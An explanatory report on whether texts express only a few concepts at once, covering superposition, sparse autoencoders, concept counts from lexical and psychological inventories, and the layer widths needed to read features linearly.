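# Sparsity assumptions about language: whether only a few concepts are active in any text, and what this means for feature-based interpretability

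## What it means to say that few concepts are active in a text

The sparsity assumption about language is that any one text expresses only a few of the concepts that texts can express. A concept here is any property a text can have, such as mentioning a dog or being a question. A tennis report has some of these properties and lacks nearly all the others. The assumption matters most in interpretability, where researchers try to work out what trained neural networks represent internally. Many interpretability methods break a language model's internal state down into a short weighted sum of components, which can succeed only if such a sum exists.

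A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector, and d is the layer's width. Embedding models, which serve for searching and comparing documents, give one such vector for a whole text, with d typically in the thousands. The individual numbers rarely have a plain meaning. Most interpretability research therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which meaning belongs to directions in the d-dimensional space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as

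f(x) = Az(x).

Let x be a text and f(x) its activation vector. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and z(x) is a list of M numbers, one for each feature. A is a matrix with d rows and M columns, whose i-th column aᵢ is the direction for feature i. Written out, the equation f(x) = Az(x) is f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M. Feature i is active on x if zᵢ(x) is not zero.

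Peng and colleagues take as their example the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". If 1 stands for a property that the headline has and 0 for one that it lacks, part of z(x) looks like this:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| discusses tennis | 1 |
| mentions Novak Djokovic | 1 |
| mentions Rafael Nadal | 1 |
| discusses a championship match | 1 |
| describes an event in England | 1 |
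| describes a decisive victory | 1 |
| mentions cats | 0 |
| involves algebraic geometry | 0 |

If nothing else were active, the activation vector would be the sum of six directions. A list of values is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero, so the headline's list of concept values would be 6-sparse. But Peng and colleagues end their list of concepts with "and so on", and more are easy to add. For example, the headline is in English, it names two people, and its verb is in the present tense. Values can also be graded, for instance when a text is mostly about tennis and a little about money.

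M is usually far larger than d, since there are many more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. This is possible because a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for enormously many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. A linear readout measures a feature by taking one inner product of the activation vector with a fixed vector, such as the feature's own direction. If another active feature's direction has an inner product of 0.1 with that vector, it adds 0.1 to the reading. Ten such features, all overlapping with the same sign, add 1, which makes an absent feature look fully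 present. Superposition therefore causes little interference when few features are active together, but much more when many are.

Nobody knows A in advance, so researchers usually estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on many activation vectors. Its first half turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training reduces the difference between that sum and the original vector. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. A latent may not match a feature of the model, so the two terms are not interchangeable. L0 is the average number of latents active per input.

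### Rare features and short lists

Researchers use "sparse" to mean either that a feature is active on few inputs or that an input has few active features. Elhage and colleagues argue from the rarity of individual features, noting that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most are not part of a clause describing music. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, define their "sparsity hypothesis" as the claim that only a small number of features are active in any input, but they justify it by the rarity of each feature. Rarity supports this claim only if there are not too many features in total.

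The two properties are linked by a simple sum. Call the share of inputs on which feature i is active its activation frequency, pᵢ. Imagine a grid with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of M features, and a tick wherever a feature is active. Column i holds N × pᵢ ticks, so the whole grid holds N × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M). The total is also N times the average number of ticks in a row. Dividing by N gives

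average number of active features per input = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M.

The result holds however the features are correlated, since it only counts the same ticks in two ways.

If there are a million features and each is active on 1 input in 10,000, an average input has about 100 active features. If each is active on 1 input in 1,000, the average is about 1,000. Each feature is then still absent from 99.9 per cent of inputs, and an average input still uses only a thousandth of the features. But a sum of 1,000 directions is hardly a short description of the activations in a layer a few thousand numbers wide.

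The same effect appears on a small scale in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, who trained them on synthetic data with sets of 5, 20 and 80 features. They defined a feature's sparsity as the probability that its value is zero. With sparsity fixed at 90 per cent, an input contains on average half an active feature in the set of 5, two in the set of 20 and eight in the set of 80.

A feature that is active on every input adds 1 to the average number of active features, as much as 10,000 features that are each active on 1 input in 10,000. A few hundred common features could therefore make up most of the features active in a typical text while being a negligible part of the dictionary. SAEs do contain latents that are active on a large share of inputs, which researchers call dense latents.

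Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the intuition behind the assumption: "any given piece of text only expresses a small fraction of possible concepts". This claim about fractions is very hard to dispute, but their theorems depend on k, the number of active concepts. With linear readouts, the width that a layer needs grows roughly as the square of k. Deng and colleagues instead require k to be much smaller than the layer's width, d. A text that expresses 1,000 concepts out of a million expresses a small fraction of them, but fails this condition in a layer of width 1,000.

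### What goes into the count

Even a definite value of k can be either a maximum or an average. For Garg and colleagues, and for Peng and colleagues, k is a limit that no input may exceed. Deng and colleagues want a measure that is close to k when an average of k features are fully active, and L0 is also an average. If the average is 100, up to one input in ten could have 1,000 active features. If a million features switched on independently, each with probability 1 in 10,000, the count would almost always fall between 70 and 130. But concepts in real texts occur in groups. A text that mentions Djokovic probably also discusses tennis, and quite possibly Wimbledon, so a maximum estimated from the average by assuming independence is likely to be too low.

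The unit of text matters at least as much. Elhage and colleagues give examples about tokens, while the headline used by Peng and colleagues is a whole text. Suppose again that a million features are each active on 1 token in 10,000, and that their occurrences fall at random over documents of 1,000 tokens. Each feature then appears in about 9.5 per cent of documents, so a token has 100 active features on average and a document has about 95,000. Real concepts cluster (an article about music mentions music many times), so the real figure for documents is lower, perhaps much lower. Still, one can't infer k for sentences or documents from k for tokens without knowing how much the tokens' active features overlap.

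The number of active concepts also depends on how small values are counted. *Word Equations* (2020) contains word vectors written as weighted sums of named components. The sum for "carbon" begins with 0.79 times "nitrogen", minus 0.38 times a component for capitalization, plus 0.3 times "fossil". It has 20 terms, but only ten have a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, so the number of active components depends on the threshold somebody chooses. In the sum for "reefs", "islands" has a weight of 0.68 and "witches" has a weight of −0.0041, but a strict count of non-zero entries counts both equally.

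### Three claims about sparsity

One can assert that few things are active about a text, about a model's internal state, or about the output of a tool:

- The claim about texts: any one text has only a few of the properties on some list of concepts. It involves no model, and its truth depends on the list and on the unit of text.
- The claim about activations: a model's activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few feature directions. This is the sparsity hypothesis of Deng and colleagues.
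- The tool's setting: an SAE or a similar method describes each activation vector with a few entries of its dictionary. Whoever trains the tool chooses how few, directly or through a penalty.

The claim about texts could be true even if the claim about activations is false, because a model might store some properties in a form other than a direction, or its activation vectors might carry much besides the concepts in the text. The claim about activations could also be true when the claim about texts is false. For example, a page of a novel may express thousands of concepts, of which a small model represents only thirty. An SAE built to keep exactly 50 latents active on every input will use 50 for both a seven-word headline and a paragraph of tax law, so the count doesn't measure how many concepts either text contains. How well those latents reconstruct the activation vector, and whether they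 are meaningful, can count as evidence.

The claim about texts and the claim about activations are different, but they are easy to confuse because both use the symbol z(x). Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, which can exist without any language model. This report calls such a function a concept. They then use these functions in the equation f(x) = Az(x). If the equation holds for such features, the number of concepts in the text and the number of directions in the sum are the same k. It is an empirical hypothesis that the two numbers are equal in a real model.

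### Where the assumption comes from

The idea reached language research from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors from a large set can represent any natural image. They treated an image as a weighted sum of basis functions (small patterns of light and dark) and looked for patterns and weights that minimized the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. They obtained 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten nature scenes. Most were localized and oriented, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to.

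Olshausen and Field's controls help distinguish sparsity in the data from sparsity produced by the tool. Under the same penalty, the weights were far more sharply peaked around zero with the learned patterns than with random ones (kurtosis, a measure of peakedness, was 20 versus 7). This difference is evidence of structure in the images. But the weights for the random patterns were also peaked, which they attributed to the penalty itself.

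Computational linguists then applied sparse coding to word vectors, where a program learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that appear around it. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91 per cent of them zero. That leaves about 270 non-zero entries per word, nearly as many as the original vector had numbers. The percentage was also partly the researchers' choice, since they considered only configurations with at least 90 per cent zeros. In a more informative test, human judges saw four words that ranked highest on one dimension of the vectors and a fifth from the bottom half, and had to pick out the fifth (as in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity"). They were right 57 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse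 ones. So the sparse dimensions were easier to interpret, which is a reason to use the method whether or not 270 is the right number of non-zero entries.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used much shorter lists. Their dictionary had about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and each word could use at most five. The atoms for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers atom is a mistake, and they report that the last one or two atoms often are. They kept the limit at five for all words because varying it seemed to bring no gain, and because a higher limit often added atoms that matched no sense of the word. The 200 ambiguous words in their test set had 704 dictionary senses, about 3.5 each, so a typical word would need fewer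 than five atoms.

These are counts of what a word can mean across all its uses, which differ from the number of concepts active where the word occurs. Arora and colleagues mention in passing that the topic at a typical place in a text combines around three or four atoms. Their atoms are broad topics, however, and they note that English has far more than 2,000 word senses. With a finer dictionary, more atoms could well be active at the same place.

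From 2022, research turned to the features of language models, whose activation vectors for each token depend on context. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks, using synthetic data whose sparsity they set themselves. To argue that real language is sparse, they gave examples such as Martin Luther King but did not count how many features a token has. Deng and colleagues later estimated this number from the activations of real models. Garg and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues, returned to theory. They prove theorems for a given k, and the reader has to supply its value.

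## How many concepts a text expresses

One way to estimate k is to take a list that linguists or psychologists compiled for purposes unrelated to language models, and count how many of its entries apply to a given text. The simplest such list is a vocabulary, in which each word gives one concept, "contains this word". A text of 20 words can have at most 20 of these concepts out of perhaps 100,000.

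Word frequencies also show how uneven the distribution of concepts can be. By Zipf's law, which holds roughly in large collections of text, the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is about 12.1, so the r-th word makes up 1/(12.1 × r) of the text. The most common word would then make up about 8 per cent of the text, the 1,000th about 1 word in 12,000, and the 10,000th about 1 in 121,000. Only 82 words would have a frequency above 1 in 1,000, and the top 240 or so would account for half of the text.

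The number of active concepts still depends on the length of the text. Each position holds exactly one word. A random draw of 1,000 words with these frequencies would include about 620 different ones (a real text of that length repeats words more). The same list therefore gives a k of 1 for a position, up to 20 for a sentence and several hundred for a page or two.

### Senses, topics and propositions

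Many words have several meanings, so a list of meanings is closer to a list of concepts than a list of words is. WordNet, a large lexical database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms called synsets, each standing for one meaning. Its *wnstats* page lists 117,659 synsets and 155,287 words and phrases for version 3.0. Of those words and phrases, 26,896 have more than one sense, with an average of about three each. Open English Wordnet, a similar open-source database, has 120,564 synsets. Readers normally settle on one sense per word in context, so the number of concepts in a text is roughly its number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the only parts of speech that WordNet covers.

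Topic models use far fewer and broader concepts. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation, describes each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. Researchers choose the number of topics, and they usually choose a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data) that favours mixtures dominated by a few of them. With 100 topics and a prior parameter of 0.01 for each, the prior alone implies that an average document has about 2.3 topics with a weight above 10 per cent and 4.5 above 1 per cent. All 100 weights are above zero, so counting every nonzero weight gives 100 topics. The fitted weights can differ from the prior, but some of their sparsity comes from it, as with the penalty of Olshausen and Field.

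Psycholinguists measure how much a text conveys by counting propositions, each of which is a relation or property together with whatever it applies to, such as "buy (sister, celery)". Idea density is the number of propositions per word. A common shortcut for estimating it is to count verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, which usually gives about one proposition for every two words of English prose. A 500-word page would then express about 250 propositions. This count grows in proportion to the text's length, while the number of topics may stay the same. It can't be converted into a fraction of all possible propositions, because there is no fixed list of them and people can form an unlimited number.

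### What people list and what they accept

Property norms are the most direct psychological evidence. To collect them, psychologists give people the name or picture of an object, such as celery, ask them to list its properties, and merge the answers that mean the same. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) reviews the main collections in English. The widely used norms from McRae and colleagues (2005) have about 2,526 different properties for 541 objects. A later Cambridge collection has about 2,725 for 638 objects, and one based on pictures has 5,520 for 995.

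Each object has only a few of these properties. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) introduces the Cambridge collection and compares it with McRae's on the 415 objects that both contain. It counts a property only if at least five of about 30 participants named it. Objects averaged 12.2 properties in McRae's norms and 14.4 in the Cambridge norms.

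Such short lists fit the argument in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) that people store the properties a thing has, not the countless ones it lacks. It would be wasteful, for example, to remember that celery has no wheels, engine or feathers. The paper builds word vectors with few non-zero entries and no negative ones. Its argument supports leaving absent properties at zero, but doesn't establish how many properties are present. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) also lists human intuitions among the motives for sparse representations of language.

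The length of the lists depends on the task as well as on what people know. McRae's booklets had ten blank lines per noun, Devereux and colleagues asked for at least five properties, and Antal and de Almeida asked for exactly three. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* warns against reading property norms as "a verbatim readout of semantic representations", since some aspects of meaning are hard to put into words. More importantly, people leave out a great deal that they know. Most participants list a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

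That example comes from *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, in which Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap. They collected properties from people and kept a random sample of about 8,200. One language model, Flan-T5, then judged every pair of object and property that nobody had listed, and another, GPT-4o, checked the pairs that Flan-T5 had accepted. The average rose from about 20 properties per object to about 700, or 8.5 per cent of the list. The share of properties that belonged to only one object fell from 78 per cent to 5 per cent.

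The figure of 700 is best read as an upper estimate. Flan-T5 accepted 534,010 new pairs, about 680 per object, so the average can only reach 700 if GPT-4o rejected hardly any of them. Suresh and colleagues tested the procedure on 6,122 pairs on which human judges all agreed, and report a d′ (a measure of how well a judge tells true cases from false ones) above 3. But a judge with a d′ of 3 who errs equally often in both directions still accepts nearly 7 per cent of false pairs. If an object lacks 7,500 properties, that is about 500 false entries. The human judges were also told to accept anything that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog.

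Many of the added properties appear to be real. Suresh and colleagues asked people which of two objects was more similar to a third, choosing 1,424 cases in which the short and long lists implied opposite answers. In 86 per cent of these cases, the majority chose the answer implied by the long lists. The true average is therefore probably well above 20, but we can't tell from these data whether it is nearer to 200 or to 700.

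### Counting one sentence

Here is an ordinary sentence of 20 words: "After work my sister bought some fresh celery, put it in her car and drove slowly back home before dark."

WordNet covers 12 of these words (work, sister, bought, fresh, celery, put, car, drove, slowly, back, home and dark), so assigning one sense to each gives 12 synsets. The shortcut for idea density gives 11 propositions, or 0.55 per word.

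Property norms describe objects, but putting "mentions something that" in front of an entry turns it into a property of a text. For example, the sentence mentions something that is crunchy and something that has doors. McRae's list for celery, reproduced in *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning*, has 15 entries, including "is stringy" and "eaten with dips". If the car's list has the average length of about 12 and doesn't overlap with celery's, about 27 properties apply to the sentence. With the longer lists of Suresh and colleagues, the total is between 700 and 1,400, depending on how many properties celery and cars share.

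| Inventory | Entries in total | Entries that apply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synsets | 117,659 | 12 | 0.01% |
| Propositions | no limit | 11 | none |
| Properties that people list (McRae) | about 2,526 | about 27 | 1% |
| Properties that models accept (Suresh and colleagues) | about 8,200 | 700 to 1,400 | 9 to 17% |

The largest count is more than 100 times the smallest, and the shares differ by a factor of about 1,000. Even the last row is incomplete, since it covers only two of the 20 words, and sisters, work and driving also have properties.

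A longer list doesn't necessarily give a higher count. WordNet has by far the most entries of the three finite lists but gives the lowest count, because the senses of a word exclude one another in context. If lexicographers divided every sense into ten finer ones, the list would grow tenfold, but the sentence's count would still be 12. Several properties, however, can apply at once. Celery is green, long, edible and crunchy, so adding a property to the list can raise the count.

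### Concepts that a text lacks

The lists so far consist almost entirely of positive concepts, but "is not about cats" is also a property that a text can have. If a function z is 1 for texts about cats and 0 for others, then 1 − z is also a function of the text, and so a feature by the definition of Garg and colleagues. This feature is 1 for nearly every text. If a list contains the negation of every concept on it, exactly half of the list applies to any text. Adding negations to the 8,200 properties of Suresh and colleagues gives 16,400, of which celery has 8,200 (700 positive and 7,500 negative).

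One answer is that a text doesn't express everything that is true of it. A tennis report that never mentions cats and a review complaining that a film has no cats are both "not about cats" in some sense, but only the review expresses an absence. People do sometimes find an absence worth stating. In the sample of answers for "turtle" that Devereux and colleagues print, 23 participants mention a shell and one says that turtles are not dangerous. Counting only what a text expresses excludes most negations, but k then depends on what counts as expressing something, which is harder to define than what is true of a text.

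Peng and colleagues avoid this problem with an argument from economy. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could coin the single word "sidewalktree" for it. This saves a word when describing that scene, but describing a tree that stands alone then takes "sidewalktree" plus another new word, "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree". Keeping descriptions short therefore favours a vocabulary of positive words that can be combined. The argument assumes that lone trees occur and that short descriptions are the aim. It is a reason to choose a sparse list of concepts, so the sparsity of the descriptions is partly a result of that choice.

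### Concepts that come with others

A text about tennis is also about sport, describes an event and involves people. Broader concepts like these apply whenever the narrower ones do. In WordNet, every noun ultimately falls under "entity", as McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond explain. The word "car" falls under 11 broader concepts, which a text expresses whenever it mentions a car: motor vehicle, self-propelled vehicle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle, conveyance, instrumentality, artifact, whole, object, physical entity and entity.

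This increases the number of active concepts, but only up to a limit. In a hierarchy with D levels where each concept has one parent, k specific concepts can activate at most k × D concepts in total, and fewer if they share ancestors. If all 12 synsets in the celery sentence had chains as long as that of "car", the total would rise from 12 to at most 144, which is still only about 0.1 per cent of WordNet.

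Counting logical combinations increases the number of concepts even more. If 12 concepts out of 117,659 apply to a text, then so do 66 pairs joined by "and", such as "mentions celery and a car". A pair joined by "or", such as "mentions celery or a violin", applies if either half does, so about 1.4 million of these apply. Few people would call these combinations separate concepts, but they fit the definition of a concept as any property of a text. Excluding them requires a further rule, for instance that a list should not contain anything that follows from its other entries.

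Compiling property norms required rules of this kind, some of which raise the count while others lower it. Following McRae's method, Devereux and colleagues split "has a long neck" into "has a long neck" and "has a neck", which adds an implied property. They removed broader categories such as "is a bird" before counting because researchers don't normally regard them as true semantic features. Antal and de Almeida criticize the splitting because it can make the lists redundant. In Peng and colleagues' theory, a parent feature can be active whenever one of its child features is, and both then count toward k.

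Some properties apply to almost every text. Nearly all texts in an English collection, for example, are in English, contain a verb and mention some entity. If a list of concepts includes 300 such properties, they alone add about 300 to k, much as dense latents add to the L0 of an SAE.

### Making zero the usual value

Negated and ever-present concepts have a common remedy, which is to record only departures from what is usual. Let uᵢ be the usual value of concept i, and let u be the list of all these values. Then

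f(x) = Az(x) = Au + A(z(x) − u).

The term Au is the same for every text, so only z(x) − u now has to be sparse. In a mostly English collection, the concept "is in English" has a usual value of 1, so its entry in z(x) − u is non-zero only for the rare text in another language. "Is not about cats" also has a usual value of 1, so its entry is non-zero only for texts about cats.

For a concept that either applies or doesn't, with activation frequency pᵢ, the better choice of usual value lowers the frequency to the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. The average number of active concepts becomes

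min(p₁, 1 − p₁) + min(p₂, 1 − p₂) + … + min(p_M, 1 − p_M),

which is never more than before. Suppose a list has 10,000 concepts that each apply to 1 text in 1,000, another 200 that apply to half of all texts, and 50 that apply to 99 per cent. Before the change an average text has 10 + 100 + 49.5 = 159.5 active concepts. Afterwards it has 10 + 100 + 0.5 = 110.5. The remedy works very well for the 50 common concepts and does nothing for the 200 balanced ones, which now make up nine-tenths of the total.

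Balanced concepts, whose two values are both common, are easy to find. A text may be in the past tense or not, favourable or unfavourable, formal or informal, in the first person or not. These concepts are not sparse whichever value is treated as zero. They concern the manner of a text more than its subject, so the usual examples of sparsity (cats, algebraic geometry, Martin Luther King) tend not to include them. Graded concepts can be even harder to treat as sparse. If formality varies smoothly from text to text, there may be no single value common enough to serve as zero.

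This reply also makes the number of active concepts depend on the collection, because the collection determines what is usual. In a collection that is half English and half Chinese, "is in English" is a balanced concept, so adding Chinese texts changes the number of active concepts in an English sentence even though the sentence stays the same. The sparsity assumption then becomes the claim that a text differs from the other texts in its collection in only a few respects.

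The form of the hypothesis also changes. The equation f(x) = Az(x) gains a constant term, and some entries of z(x) − u are negative, whereas Peng and colleagues require all feature values to be zero or positive. Reversing a direction and renaming its concept, for example from "is in English" to "is not in English", restores the signs. For a very common property, the negated concept therefore gives the sparser description. None of this makes broader concepts sparser. Most texts are not about sport, so the usual value for "sport" is already zero, and it still becomes active together with "tennis".

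### Rarity without a value of k

There is strong evidence that any one text expresses only a small fraction of the concepts on a list, provided that the list contains positive concepts about subject matter. Few words, word senses or properties of objects apply to any one sentence, and even the most generous count in the table leaves more than 80 per cent of its list unused. The result changes only if the list consists mostly of negations, alternatives joined by "or", or properties that most texts share.

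But nothing about the celery sentence makes 12 a more accurate count than 1,400. Garg and colleagues proved that the width linear readouts need grows roughly quadratically with this count, so going from 12 to 1,400 multiplies the width by more than 13,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Part of the gap comes from whether one counts everything that is true of what a text mentions, or only the fewest concepts from which the rest follow. Knowing that the sentence mentions celery is enough to infer that it mentions something green, edible and crunchy. A language model could similarly represent "celery" with one direction and derive crunchiness in a later layer when a prediction depends on it. Its k might then be close to WordNet's count. Or it could have separate directions for crunchy, green and edible, and activate all of them at the word "celery", along with hundreds more. Dictionaries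 and property norms can't show which a model does.

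## How sparsity lets a model store more features than it has dimensions

Whether a model can afford hundreds of active directions at the word "celery" depends on how well its later layers can still read each one. Let bᵢ be the vector that a linear readout uses for feature i, and write ⟨b, a⟩ for the inner product of b and a. Choose the length of bᵢ so that ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1. Since f(x) = Az(x), the reading is then

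⟨bᵢ, f(x)⟩ = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j.

The term zᵢ is the correct value and the sum is the interference. Inactive features have zⱼ = 0, so at most k terms of the sum are nonzero. Some of these raise the reading and others lower it, depending on their signs.

A feature's readout can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have an inner product of 0.6. The readouts (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" recover both values without interference. As Garg and colleagues point out, each feature's readout must have little overlap with the other features' directions, though the directions themselves may overlap heavily.

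With more features than dimensions, no choice of readouts removes all the interference. If each readout is the feature's own direction, scaled to length 1, then with M features in d dimensions at least one pair must overlap by √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))) or more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit, known as the Welch bound, in its survey of the theory. For a million features in a layer of width 4,096, the limit is about 0.016. One overlap of that size does no harm, but 32 of them with the same sign add up to about 0.5.

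### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to tolerate interference between features when the features are rare. In their synthetic data, each feature was zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list of feature values by a matrix to get a shorter hidden vector. It then multiplied the hidden vector by the transpose of the same matrix and added a bias, which gave a list of the original length. One version stopped there, and the other also applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimized the squared error on each feature, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

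With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, the linear version always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was active on every input. As sparsity S rose, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At first these formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions. At higher sparsity, features formed other arrangements, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later classified all of these shapes mathematically.

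An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sharing a dimension works better when features are rare. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability p, share a single dimension. If one points in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction, the hidden value is z₁ − z₂. A ReLU applied to this value gives z₁, and a ReLU applied to its negative gives z₂. Both outputs are correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead keeps one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the error is p. At p = 0.1, the shared dimension has an error of 0.02 and the dedicated one an error of 0.1. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01.

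Sharing a dimension here gives a lower error than dropping a feature whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of 0. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of z₁ − z₂ explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied a related toy model with independent features. After subtracting each feature's average, they found that sharing a dimension could be optimal only if the feature's kurtosis was above 3, the value for a normal distribution. For a feature that is either on or off, this means it is active less than about 21 per cent of the time or more than about 79 per cent. A feature that is nearly always active therefore meets this condition, as a rare one does, but a feature that is active about half the time, such as the past tense,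 does not.

Some combinations of active features cannot be recovered from the hidden vector by any method. For example, a model can store three features in a plane as directions 120 degrees apart, the widest possible spacing. When only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so if all three features are equally active, the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input. Sparsity helps by ruling such inputs out.

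### Reading features with a non-linear method

The toy networks have at most a few dozen dimensions. In general, the width a layer needs depends on how its features are read. The smallest widths come from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its classical theorem, from about 2006, is that when the width is a suitable constant times k log(M/k), there is a matrix A that allows every k-sparse list z to be recovered exactly from Az.

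Many different lists z′ satisfy Az′ = f(x), because there are more features than dimensions. The recovery method, basis pursuit, picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable matrices, including many random ones, this is always the original list.

The proof relies on A nearly preserving the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. Two different k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k places, so their difference is such a vector. A therefore can't shrink the difference to zero, and the two lists must produce different activation vectors. The same reasoning bears on whether a decomposition is unique. Basis pursuit avoids interference because it fits all the features jointly. If the "celery" feature already accounts for part of the activation vector, that part no longer counts towards other features whose directions overlap with the "celery" direction.

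The theorem assumes that A is known, that z has at most k non-zero entries, and that A has the length-preserving property. Wide angles between directions don't guarantee this property, as the three directions in the plane show. Small errors in the activation vector lead to only small errors in the recovered list.

### One linear readout for every input

A neuron in the next layer takes one inner product, adds a bias and applies an activation function, so it can't carry out basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear readouts to recover all M features with an error below ε on every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log M is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary.

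The proof that k² log M is enough uses random directions. Fill A with entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flips, and use each feature's own direction as its readout. The overlap between two directions is then an average of d random signs. It exceeds a limit μ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is at most M²exp(−dμ²/2). Now set μ = ε/k. Even if k active features all interfere with the same sign, their overlaps add up to less than k × ε/k = ε. To keep the probability of a bad matrix below δ, it is enough that

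d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln M + ln(1/δ)).

The required width grows with the square of k, the number of active features, because each overlap must be k times smaller than the permitted error, and halving the overlaps takes four times the width.

Proving that no other design can do much better is harder, because the readouts may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider an M-by-M table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, because every readout must respond to its own feature. Its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d, because everything passes through d dimensions. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of M/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair with an overlap above ε/k.

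Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least one readout responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When exactly those k features are fully active, the interference exceeds ε and the readout fails.

Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help. An increasing activation function leaves the order of the readings unchanged, so if a cut-off separates texts with a feature from texts without it after the function is applied, some cut-off also separates them before. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for this case when features are either on or off.

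### One fixed set of active features

The failing input in that proof is a combination of features picked to do the most damage. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what happens on a typical combination instead. He fixes a set of at most k active features and then draws all the feature directions at random, independently of that set and of the values. The interference on any readout is then a sum of k small numbers with random signs, which mostly cancel. Each number is typically about 1/√d in size. With equal signs their sum would be about k/√d, but with random signs it is only about √(k/d). Without noise, the error stays below ε for all M features, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

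d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ).

This width is of order k log M, so it grows in proportion to k rather than k². Vompa ran 40,000 trials with different random draws for each of many combinations of k, M, d and ε, with up to 4,096 features. As failures became rare, their rate approached the one predicted by a normal approximation. Because these trials also used random directions, they confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about trained models.

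The two results use δ for different probabilities. For Garg and colleagues, δ is the chance that a random matrix is bad, and with a good matrix the readouts work on every k-sparse input. In Vompa's theorem, a matrix can work for one set of active features and fail for another, so with δ = 0.01, up to 1 per cent of all sets could fail on average. For ten active features out of a million, lowering δ ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, increases the width only from about 1,530 to about 2,270.

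### The widths for a million features

With M = 1,000,000, a permitted error of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give the following widths.

| Requirement | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One linear readout per feature, all k-sparse inputs (Garg and colleagues) | about 26,000 | about 2,600,000 |
| One linear readout per feature, one fixed set, no noise (Vompa) | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |
| Basis pursuit, all k-sparse inputs: k ln(M/k), without its constant | 115 | 921 |

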